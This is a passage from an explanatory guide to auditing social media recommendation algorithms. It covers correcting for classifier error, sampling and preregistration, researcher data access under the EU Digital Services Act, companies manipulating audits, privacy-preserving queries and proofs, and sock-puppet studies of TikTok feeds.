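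| Other posts flagged | 48 | 47.2 |
| **All posts flagged** | **84** | **97.6** |

The apparent amplification is 97.6 ÷ 84 − 1, or about +16%, but the true figure is +40%. False alarms add almost the same number of posts to both feeds, which pulls the ratio towards 1. The apparent lift of 1.36 points is much closer to the true lift of 1.6 points.

If the auditor knows the error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts, in effect, from this relationship:

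flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

and solves it for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.084 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.04 for the chronological feed and (0.0976 − 0.05) ÷ 0.85 = 0.056 for the algorithmic feed, which brings amplification back to +40%. The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade text.

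The corrected amplification depends heavily on the auditor's estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the true rate is 5%, an estimate of 4% gives a corrected amplification of +31%, and an estimate of 6% gives +57%. The corrected lift stays at about 1.6 points in both cases. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within one point, people would have to label about 1,800 harmless posts. If the flagged rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate, the formula gives a negative number of toxic posts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the same correction to count similar comments in peer reviews, sets such results to zero.

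A worse problem arises when the classifier's error rates differ between the two feeds. Say the false-alarm rate is 5% in the chronological feed but 3% in the algorithmic one, perhaps because the algorithmic feed has fewer in-jokes between friends. The classifier then flags 78.7 posts per 1,000 in the algorithmic feed. An auditor who uses 5% for both feeds will get a corrected rate of 34 toxic posts per 1,000 and report that the algorithm *reduces* toxicity by 16%.

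Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. A language model graded two others on biology questions and was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one of them. Correcting both scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, a large enough mismatch in error rates made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. An auditor should therefore have people label a sample from each feed and estimate each feed's error rates separately. Fiedler also tested PPI++, which starts from the rate in the human-labelled sample and adjusts it based on how the classifier's rate in that sample differs from its rate in all the data. PPI++ held up better than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the classifier was poor, but it also needs human labels from each side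 of the comparison.

### Language models as labellers

Auditors used to rely on specialised classifiers, such as Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. To extend a series of Perspective scores into 2027, auditors have to run both Perspective and its replacement on the same posts before the shutdown. Otherwise, a change of classifier could look like a change in the feed.

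Many researchers now give a general language model the post, a definition and a list of permitted answers. The TikTok advert audit did roughly this, using a model that looked at three frames from each video. Two researchers then independently labelled 113 videos. The model's label for the type of advert matched one researcher's for 90.3% of the videos and the other's for 88.5%, while the two researchers' labels matched each other for 94.7%. Both the model and the researchers struggled with political videos, many of which were AI-generated satire or clips about Pakistani politics, so the team dropped that topic.

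KInIT suggests setting a minimum accuracy in advance, such as 90%, and improving the labeller if it falls short. This is sensible when each label is fairly common, but for rare content overall accuracy is misleading, as is overall agreement between reviewers. In the example's chronological feed, a classifier that never flags anything is 96% accurate, while the useful one is only 94.8% accurate. Auditors should report sensitivity and the false-alarm rate instead.

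Measuring sensitivity takes many labels. A random sample needs 2,500 posts to include about 100 toxic ones, so auditors often check extra posts that the classifier has flagged. If they check 100 flagged and 100 unflagged posts from the chronological feed, they will find about 43 toxic posts among the flagged ones and probably none or one among the unflagged. Pooling the two batches would make sensitivity look like 99% and the false-alarm rate like 36%. Auditors have to weight each batch by its share of the feed to recover the true 90% and 5%, and they should make the unflagged batch much larger.

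Matching totals are weak evidence that a model labels individual items correctly, because errors can cancel. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a language model labelled 21.8% of nearly 26,000 TikTok comments as anti-immigrant, close to the 21.7% in a separate set that people had labelled. A model could match that rate and still mislabel many comments. In the same study, one language model checked 500 comments that another had filtered out and found no mistakes. But two models can miss the same mistakes, and according to the paper, human labels would make the check stronger.

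In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often labelling errors lead to wrong conclusions. They used 18 language models to repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong, most often because they missed a real effect. Near the usual threshold for statistical significance, the figure approached 70%. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes, but high accuracy did not remove the risk in this study.

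Using only 100 human labels would have given a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for mixing human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections also controlled false positives, but they made real effects easier to miss. A hundred labels wouldn't be enough for the toxicity example, because they would include about four toxic posts. The practical compromise is to have a model label everything, have people label a few thousand posts from each feed, and treat any result near the threshold as unsettled.

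### How many accounts an audit needs

Suppose the auditor runs 20 accounts on each feed and records 200 posts per account. That is 4,000 posts per feed, but posts within one account resemble each other. If one account follows an angry football forum, dozens of the posts recorded for it may be toxic for the same reason.

Statisticians describe this resemblance with a number called ρ (rho), the intraclass correlation. It is 0 if posts from the same account are no more alike than posts from different accounts, and 1 if every post in an account has the same label. With m posts per account, the *design effect* is the factor by which clustering increases the variance of the estimated rate:

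design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 4,000 posts carry as much information as 4,000 ÷ 10.95, or about 365, independent posts.

If the auditor treats all 4,000 posts as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the lift runs from 0.7 to 2.5 percentage points, and the algorithm appears to raise toxicity. Including the design effect widens the interval to between −1.5 and 4.7 points, so the auditor can't tell whether the algorithm raises or lowers toxicity.

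Recording more posts from the same accounts barely helps. At 400 posts per account, the sample carries as much information as 382 independent posts, and the limit for 20 accounts is 400, however many posts the auditor records. Doubling the number of accounts instead doubles the information, to about 731 independent posts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a lift of 1.6 points, the auditor would need about 150 accounts per feed if people labelled every post correctly. With the imperfect classifier, the auditor would need about 380 if flags cluster as strongly as toxicity does. These figures depend on ρ, which the auditor can estimate from a small pilot.

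A *cluster bootstrap* deals with this without a formula. The auditor draws 20 accounts at random from the 20 in the sample, allowing repeats, keeps all the posts from each one, and recalculates the result. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole scientific papers instead of accounts. It also redrew the classifier's sensitivity and false-alarm rate each time, so the interval included uncertainty about those too. Huszár and colleagues resampled both days and the members of each party, because a few very active politicians could otherwise dominate a party's result.

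### Preregistration and multiple tests

The auditor has now made many choices, and each could tilt the result. Baumann and colleagues varied only the labelling model and the prompt. By picking among their 18 models and a few rewordings, they could produce a statistically significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no real effect existed. Where there was a real effect, they could reverse its direction 68% of the time.

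Preregistration means writing down the choices, with a date, before seeing the results. For the toxicity example, the plan would include the five definitions, the number of accounts, the labelling model and its exact prompt, the correction for classifier errors, the main comparison, and the rule for excluding broken accounts. An auditor who worries about warning the platform can use a registry that keeps the plan private until the audit ends. The auditor can change the plan if, say, the platform redesigns its app halfway through, as long as they report the change.

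Huszár and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses about abuse, polarization and misinformation in late 2019. In June 2020 they decided to focus on politics because better outside data was available. That explanation is reasonable, but readers cannot check it because they did not publish the original document.

Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, even if the tests are preregistered. Suppose the auditor also compares the feeds on 19 other outcomes, such as spam, nudity and health claims, and the algorithm has no effect on any of the 20. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

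The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each result would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feeds were really the same. This correction keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict and is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.0025, the next with 0.005, the next with 0.0075 and so on, and accepts every result up to the last one below its threshold. If the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03, and none of the larger ones passes, Bonferroni accepts one finding and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts three.

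Bonferroni makes more sense when a single finding could lead to a fine, and Benjamini–Hochberg when the aim is to decide which problems to investigate next. An auditor mainly worried about toxicity can name it in advance as the only primary outcome and check any interesting results among the other 19 outcomes with new data. This avoids most of the loss of statistical power that correction causes.

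## Getting access and checking that the evidence reflects normal operation

The company under audit holds most of the data needed for the audit. An auditor with a few test accounts can answer different questions from one who can search the company's logs, so the auditor should work out early which kind of access the question needs.

### What each kind of access can show

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
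| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | Whatever the app shows the auditor's own accounts | How the system treats those accounts | Whether real users get similar feeds |
| Research interface | Posts and public counts, supplied in bulk by the platform | What people post and how others respond | Who saw each post |
| User-supplied data | Records of what volunteers saw | The volunteers' exposure | Whether other users saw the same |
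| Internal logs | Records of what every user saw, and sometimes the posts the system passed over | Exposure across the whole population | What people would have seen under another ranking |
| Right to run experiments | Random assignment of users to different feeds | What a change to the feed causes | Which component is responsible, unless the experiment isolates it |
| Model and weights | The trained ranking model | How it scores a given post for a given history | What the live system showed, without its real inputs and settings |

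More privileged access doesn't always include the less privileged kinds. Outsiders have been able to run X's ranking model since August 2026, but they can't use it to find out how many people in Germany saw toxic posts last March. With logs, they could count those people, but they couldn't work out what would happen if everyone switched to a chronological feed, because people who choose that feed differ from people who don't. Huszár and colleagues could study this on Twitter only because the company had chosen its chronological group at random.

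Researchers outside the company usually have only the first three kinds. *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) points out that the company decides what a research interface contains, and may leave out what users saw or supply only totals. Scraping uses software to copy what a web page displays, so it doesn't depend on what the company puts in the interface. But the software needs constant attention because page layouts change, and platforms' terms of service have often restricted scraping.

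Platforms also now offer fewer research interfaces. X withdrew free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Anyone can type questions into a chatbot and record the answers, but only the company's logs show what real people ask, how long they talk and which standing instructions were in force.

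### Data access under the Digital Services Act

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms and search engines if they are studying systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections or children. They apply directly to the company for public data under Article 40(12), which has been in force since 2023. They apply to a national regulator for internal data under Article 40(4), a route that opened in October 2025. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request.

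The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out how researchers can request internal data. Its examples include records of what individual users saw, data used to personalise recommendations, results of A/B tests, and changelogs for moderation systems. That is most of what the toxicity audit would need. The regulation covers tests a company has already run, but it doesn't give researchers a right to order new ones.

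Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers can also ask for data that isn't listed. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report of a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, describes the catalogues as still superficial. Applicants therefore have to work out what a company probably holds, and published code can help. For instance, X's code has an option to keep a log of left-wing and right-wing posts, so a researcher could request that log by name.

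Most of the large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides most applications. Researchers can apply to it directly or through the regulator in their own country, which makes an initial assessment. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, each applicant must meet seven conditions:

1. They belong to a research organisation.
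2. They are independent of commercial interests.
3. They disclose who is paying for the research.
4. They can keep the data secure and confidential.
5. They need the data, and the period it covers, for their research.
6. The research concerns systemic risks in the EU or measures to reduce them.
7. They will publish the results free of charge.

The regulator has 80 working days to decide, and can extend this if it gives reasons. If it approves the request, it also decides how the researchers will access the data. It may have them use a secure computing environment, where they can analyse the data but not take it away.

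The company can ask for changes on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would create serious security or confidentiality problems. Commercial objections alone don't automatically justify refusal, but they may lead to tighter conditions. If the regulator rejects the company's objections, the company can propose mediation, which the regulator can decline. Mediation can take up to 65 working days, including the time to request it and appoint a mediator. Together with the initial 80, that makes 145 working days, or nearly seven months, not counting the time the regulator spends on the objections.

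On 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi's team applied for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including internal guidelines and records of reported posts. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. *If at first you don’t succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes the reasons. One was that they had not proved they qualified as researchers, although they worked full-time at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had prepared the application like a grant proposal, and concluded that they should have treated it as a legal filing, with help from the university's lawyers and security staff.

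That application was an early one, made before much official guidance existed, but others have also been slow. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). A Commission official said at the time that no researcher had yet obtained access (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). In mid-September, Bruns reported that regulators had still not approved any applications. An auditor who needs results within a year should therefore have another source of data ready.

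Article 40 has also begun to apply to chatbots. Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards* reports that the Commission has added ChatGPT to the list of services with extra duties. The Commission classed it as a search engine because the law has no category for AI models. It is unclear how far this lets researchers request data on conversations that involve no searching.

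### The decision against X

Public data should be much easier to get, but X turned down nearly everyone who asked. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined the company €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. A US congressional committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision in January 2026. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains the decision's reasoning.

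For the first five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on the requests part-time. X sometimes asked applicants for more information on one point and then rejected them on another. It turned away researchers outside the EU, although Article 40(12) requires only that the research concern risks in the EU. Meanwhile, anyone could buy equivalent data from X for $5,000 a month.

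The most useful finding for auditors in the Commission's decision is that a contract forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public data directly contradicts Article 40(12). Researchers do not need the platform's permission first, but they still have to protect the data they collect. In practice, X can detect and block scrapers, and a blocked researcher then has to show that they are eligible.

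In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will provide free access, screen applications faster and stop prohibiting eligible researchers from scraping. X has until mid-January 2027 to make these changes, and an independent audit will follow. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the audit arrangements.

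X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. In September the US Justice Department applied to support X's case, arguing that the Commission had regulated American companies outside its jurisdiction, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). If X wins, researchers could lose the clearest official statement that they are allowed to scrape.

### Terms of service and scraping in the United States

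The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 40, so researchers there depend on court rulings about what data they may collect. Two rulings limited the risk of prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court held that researchers who planned to use fake profiles to test job sites for discrimination would not commit a crime under the Act merely by breaking the sites' terms. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court found that scraping public pages probably doesn't violate the Act.

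Scraping can still breach a contract. Later in 2022 a lower court ruled that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, both by scraping and through its contractors' use of fake accounts. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), another court held that Meta's terms did not forbid scraping public pages while logged out. That helps researchers who study public posts, but a personalised feed normally appears only after a user logs in, and opening an account means accepting the terms. An auditor of recommendations therefore runs more legal risk than someone who counts public posts, and should get legal advice before creating test accounts.

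### Evidence that may not be representative

The data an auditor obtains may not reflect what ordinary users experience. The company may have made a mistake exporting the data. Researchers found inconsistencies in the data Facebook shared through Social Science One, a partnership with academics. A company may also change the system during a study, as critics say Facebook did during research on the 2020 US election, or treat the auditor differently from other users.

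*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advert library for scams. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts it found. This removed real scams, but the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair picture of the adverts in Japan, because Meta had cleaned up only the results they were looking at.

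Official explanations can be wrong too, so an auditor who checks recommendations against them may be relying on false information. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of the reasons TikTok gives for showing a video. For 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything, the stated reason was "You commented on similar videos".

The best way to guard against misleading company data is to check it against a second source that the company did not supply. In the toxicity example, if the company's log for the algorithmic feed left out 10 of the 56 toxic posts in every 1,000, the apparent rate would fall from 5.6% to 4.6%, erasing most of the difference from the chronological feed's 4%.

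Suppose many volunteers record a total of 500 posts from their own algorithmic feeds, and the auditor looks for each post in the company's log. If 1% of posts are missing from the log at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. The comparison works only if the company does not know who the volunteers are when it produces the log. The auditor should also run a pilot, because errors in clocks and recording software can look like missing data.

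Regulators usually have to tell a company about an audit in advance, according to *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025). Where the law allows, an auditor can run the same tests before the announcement, during the audit and some months later. A change that appears with the announcement and then disappears would be suspicious, although a routine update could cause the same pattern.

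To tell these apart, the auditor needs to record the time, country and app version with every observation, along with the model version and A/B test group if the company supplies them. Under the EU's regulation, companies should provide changelogs and other documentation with the data. If the feed changes sharply on a day with no logged update, the auditor can ask the company what changed that day.

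### What statistics can catch, and what outsiders cannot detect

Godinot and colleagues calculated how few answers a company would have to change to pass a simple test. Suppose an auditor asks whether a system would show a job advert to each of 200 men and 200 women, and the rule allows a gap of at most 10 percentage points. The system would show it to 11 points more of the men. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so two false answers out of 400 are enough to pass. In general:

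minimum number of changed answers = (true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group

An auditor can catch this by including some people for whom they already know the system's real answer, perhaps because they collected it earlier through an ordinary account. If the company changes m of n answers, and the auditor has k known answers:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)ᵏ

Here q is the chance that the company cannot tell a known item from the others. With 20 known items that the company cannot recognise (q = 1), the chance of catching two changed answers in 400 is only 9.5%. If the company had to change 20 answers to hide a gap of 20 points, the chance would be 64%. With the same 20 changes, it would be 40% if the company could recognise half of the known items (q = 0.5).

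Godinot and colleagues therefore propose hiding the sample from the company. The company answers a much larger set of questions, say 10,000, and sends the auditor a digest, a fingerprint that ties the company to those answers. The auditor then fetches 400 of the answers with encrypted requests, which the company's server can process without learning which answers the auditor wanted. In one version, the auditor can also check that the answers still match the digest.

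The company now has to pass the test on a sample it cannot see. If roughly half of each group would get the advert, the gap in a random sample of 200 men and 200 women will typically differ from the gap in the full set by about 5 percentage points. For a 95% chance of passing, the company would have to cut the gap in the full set from 11 points to about 1, which means changing about 500 of the 10,000 answers, or 5% instead of 0.5%. A check against the same 20 known items would then detect the changes 64% of the time.

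The random variation that makes cheating harder would also make an honest company with a true gap of 9 points fail about 42% of the time. A larger sample would make this less likely, but it would also let a dishonest company pass with fewer changes. The method is easier to apply to separate yes-or-no decisions than to a feed, where each answer depends on a user's whole history.

An auditor cannot detect every manipulation with questions alone. To judge whether a company's answers are honest, an auditor compares them with plausible outputs of a real system, using public data or a similar model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if the company knows this standard, it can always appear both fair and honest. At least one set of answers must pass both the fairness test and the plausibility test, because otherwise the auditor could fail the company without asking anything. A company that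 knows both tests can find such a set and give those answers. Asking more questions does not help if the company keeps answering with the same substitute for its real model.

Auditors should therefore keep at least some of their labelled data secret. Even then, they may not catch a company that changes its answers to remove a gap between groups. In the mathematical model used by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the chance of detection depends on how far the auditor's labels are from a set of answers with no gap, compared with how much error the auditor will tolerate. If the labels show no gap, the test cannot catch such a company. A tighter tolerance raises the chance of detection, but honest companies' systems also make mistakes, so a very tight tolerance would lead auditors to accuse those companies wrongly.

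*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) considers a company that must give the same answer whenever the auditor repeats a question. The auditor lists every model that fits the answers and asks how much the measured gap could vary among them. For a simple model, a few answers may rule out most of the possibilities. But if a model is flexible enough to produce any pattern, knowing its answers for 400 of a million users doesn't rule out any answers for the other 999,600. The auditor can still estimate the gap from a random sample, but only by assuming that the company treated the sampled users like everyone else.

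Auditors can't catch a company through outside testing alone if it can recognise every test and answer with a plausible second system. To expose it, they need records from real users, access to its internal systems or an insider willing to talk.

### Queries that protect users' privacy

Companies often say that they cannot share data without exposing their users. To address this, the computer scientists Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann have proposed that platforms answer limited questions about their relevance scores instead of handing over records. These scores estimate how well a piece of content suits each user.

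A query might work like this:

1. The auditor submits a job advert and chooses an audience of 1,000 men and 1,000 women.
2. The platform's model scores the advert for each person.
3. The platform counts how many people in each group score above a threshold. Say it finds 340 men and 300 women.
4. It adds a random number to each count and sends the auditor only the results, perhaps 329 and 311.

The random numbers provide *differential privacy*, which guarantees that adding or removing any one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε (epsilon) is a number chosen in advance. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely. For a simple count, a standard method is to draw the random numbers from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell-like curve, with a standard deviation of √2/ε, which is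 about 14 people when ε is 0.1.

In this example the true gap is 4 percentage points, but the auditor sees 1.8. Without the noise, the 95% margin of sampling error would be about ±4.1 points. With the noise, the margin is ±5.7 points, and the auditor would need about 1,600 people per group to bring it back to ±4.1. With 10,000 per group, the margin is about ±1.3 points with or without the noise, so the privacy noise reduces precision much less in large audits than in small ones.

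The platform also has to limit the number of questions, because an auditor who asked the same question 100 times could average the answers and remove most of the noise. The values of ε add up, so 20 questions at 0.1 each give a total of 2, and one person's data could then make a set of answers up to 7.4 times as likely. Several research teams might have to share one allowance.

Differential privacy protects users, but it does not show that the platform answered truthfully. The platform could run a different model for auditors or make a mistake in the count. A high relevance score also doesn't mean a person saw the advert, since budgets, competing adverts and later filters help determine which adverts are shown. Auditors would still need to compare the answers with what real users saw.

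### Proofs that a feed came from a particular model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In an audit, a company could use one to show that a particular ranking model produced a set of scores while keeping the model's weights secret. The process has four steps:

1. The company publishes a *commitment*, a short string of characters computed from the model's weights. The string does not reveal the weights, but the company can't later substitute different ones without detection.
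2. An auditor or user picks a past feed to check. The company retrieves the inputs, such as the user's history and the posts it considered.
3. The company runs the committed model on those inputs and turns the calculation into a very large set of equations. Software then produces a proof that all the equations hold.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment and compares the resulting order with what the user saw.

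In the first section's example, cutting the reply weight from 5 to 4 put the holiday photo above the political jibe. Suppose a company commits to a model that uses 4 but serves a feed that uses 5. Running the committed model correctly puts the photo first, which contradicts what the user saw. If the company instead runs the calculation with a weight of 5, the proof will not match the commitment.

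Daniel Kang, a computer scientist, and his colleagues have shown that such proofs are possible for a ranking model with the design Twitter published in 2023. They did not have Twitter's trained weights, so they could not verify anyone's actual feed.

According to Godinot and colleagues, cryptographic methods of this kind usually need the company's active cooperation and can add a great deal of computation. Checking a random sample of feeds would make more sense than checking every one. If 300 randomly chosen feeds all pass, the rule of three from the section on manual review puts the failure rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. The company would have to commit to its logs before learning which feeds the auditor had picked. Otherwise, it could alter the records to fit. It would also need to make a new commitment after every change to the model or its weights.

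Alternatively, the company can run the model on trusted hardware, a chip designed to certify which program it has executed. But the auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the company has to run the live service on that hardware.

A valid proof also covers only the calculation the company committed to. If the company leaves a post out of the candidates or supplies a false user history, the proof will still pass as long as the model processes those inputs correctly. Filters and advert placement that run outside the model need their own proofs. Volunteers' records can reveal some of these problems, for example when a post appeared on someone's screen but is missing from the list of candidates. To find posts that the company removed before anyone saw them, the auditor needs the internal logs.

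## Testing feeds with controlled accounts

An outsider who can't get a platform's logs can still open an account and record what the platform shows it. Researchers use sock-puppet accounts to imitate users under controlled conditions. Real users who differ in age also differ in many other ways, but researchers can give two sock-puppet accounts the same behaviour and different stated ages, so a consistent difference between their feeds points to stated age as the cause. However, the results apply to accounts that behave like these, and few people use TikTok in such a scripted way.

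### Running the audit

The auditor first writes down each profile's age, place, interests and rule for reacting to each item. Every profile needs several accounts, because identical accounts can get different feeds by chance or when the platform puts them in different A/B tests. Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024) ran at least eight identical crawls for each setting in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*. They also kept the crawls they compared within seconds of each other, so that new uploads couldn't explain the differences.

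A new account has no history, so the auditor has to train it. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), each account searched for its topic, watched 25 matching videos to the end, liked and bookmarked them, and ignored the rest. After a day's pause, it spent 15 days on TikTok's main feed, For You.

Watching videos may be too weak a signal on its own to trigger personalization. In *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections*, Yan and Wu (2026) first had accounts passively watch left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, and found no meaningful political personalization. They then trained 25 accounts on prominent partisan channels, checked about 60 recommended videos per account, and confirmed the intended leaning in 17. The top comments on 65 neutral election videos were largely the same across these 17 accounts, but for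 some videos, the order of the comments differed more between left-leaning and right-leaning accounts than within either group.

Dropping the other eight accounts was reasonable because the check used recommended videos, while the study measured the order of comments. If the study had measured recommended videos instead, the check would have removed the accounts that TikTok had personalized least, and the average feed would have looked more partisan than it was.

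Auditors can also find out what the platform recorded. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used data obtained under EU privacy law, which suggested that TikTok's recommender may not use explicit actions, such as likes, in some set-ups. An auditor who trained an account with likes could then mistake failed training for a feed that doesn't personalize.

During collection, the software logs every item in order, including those the account skips. The feed keeps adapting to the account's behavior, so watching every video for ten seconds gradually weakens the effect of the account's training, while watching only videos that match the training reinforces it. After collection, the auditor labels the items and compares the groups, treating each account rather than each video as an independent unit.

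Some data will be missing because platforms suspend accounts and connections fail. The auditor should report these losses separately for each group. If one group loses more accounts than the other, the remaining accounts may no longer be comparable between groups.

### How fast feeds adapt

On TikTok, the amount of training can matter a great deal. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* found that the feed typically reinforced an account's interest within the first 200 videos. Accounts in an audit of TikTok adverts described below went through 65 to 234 videos an hour, so 200 videos would take them roughly one to three hours. The variety of hashtags fell sharply as matching videos became more common, partly because a feed with more videos on one topic has less room for others.

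*WhichTok?* (2026) summarizes an audit in which swiping away from a topic or marking it "not interested" reduced recommendations of it, but later viewing could bring them back. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), which also tested TikTok's controls, warns that its accounts kept rejecting one topic and never took up another. A real person tired of football videos would probably start watching something else, which would also change the feed. So the study doesn't claim that real users' feeds would return to the old topic at the same rate.

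### TikTok before the 2024 US election

*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) used sock-puppet accounts to test whether TikTok treated the two main US parties alike. Each week from 30 April to 4 November 2024, the researchers set up 21 new accounts with stated ages of 22 to 24. In each of New York, Texas and Georgia, three accounts were Democratic and three were Republican. Another three accounts in Georgia had no political training.

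A partisan account spent its first day watching up to 400 videos for one minute each. These were the 50 most recent videos from each of eight channels chosen at random from a list for the account's party. The researchers had matched the two parties' lists by followers and likes. The account then spent six days watching up to 1,200 recommended videos for up to ten seconds each.

The researchers kept 323 of the 567 runs: about 67% of those in New York, 52% in Texas and 54% in Georgia. TikTok suspended some accounts, and others lost their internet connection, as all the Texas phones did for a stretch in July and August when nobody was available to fix them. The researchers paired Democratic and Republican accounts from the same state and week, cut the longer record to the length of the shorter, and dropped pairs with fewer than 150 videos each. They had preregistered a minimum of 500 but lowered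 it because they had overestimated how many videos the accounts would get through.

Over 27 weeks, the remaining accounts received 284,093 recommendations of 176,252 different videos. The analysis covered only the 22.8% of those videos with available English transcripts. Three language models labeled each one by whether it was political and which party it supported or attacked, and the majority label was used. This process identified 7,767 videos with a partisan stance, about 4% of all the different videos recommended.

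Republican-trained accounts received about 11.5% more same-party content than Democratic-trained ones, and Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more opposing content. "Same-party" includes attacks on the other side. Most of the difference in opposing content came from attacks on the account's own party:

| Accounts | Videos supporting the other party | Videos attacking their own party | Total opposing |
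| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic-trained | 2.9% | 14.2% | 17.1% |
| Republican-trained | 2.3% | 5.8% | 8.1% |

These shares suggest that the 7.5% is a difference in percentage points, or close to it. In relative terms, Democratic-trained accounts saw about twice as much opposing content.

Feeds in both groups became more partisan as the election approached. Each account lasted only a week, so new accounts in October were getting more partisan feeds than new accounts in May, perhaps because the videos or the audience had changed. This doesn't show that a single user's feed would become more partisan over six months. Within each week, by contrast, the amount of political content jumped after training and then declined.

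### Testing other explanations for the gap

A system that didn't favour either party could still recommend more Republican videos if TikTok had more of them or if people liked them more. The study's preprint, *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), classified 75 channels in its sample as Republican-aligned and 56 as Democratic-aligned. Among the 50 most-followed channels on each side, the median Republican channel had 1.2 million followers and the median Democratic one had 709,000. But the Democratic channels had more likes in total, 2.6 billion to 1.78 billion, and published more videos. Supply and popularity therefore don't clearly favour one side.

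To test the effect of popularity directly, the researchers simulated feeds by drawing videos at random, with better odds for those that scored higher on a public measure such as likes. Suppose a pool has 60 Republican videos and 40 Democratic ones, and each Democratic video has twice as many likes. The simulated feed would be 43% Republican and 57% Democratic, a Democratic lean of 14 points. The real feeds leaned Republican by about 20 points. None of the simulations (48 according to the main text, 39 according to the methods section) leaned Republican by that much, and many leaned Democratic.

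This is good evidence against a simple popularity explanation, but Ibrahim and colleagues accept that supply could still be a cause. The pool contained only videos that TikTok had already recommended to the test accounts, and those videos may differ from the full set on the platform.

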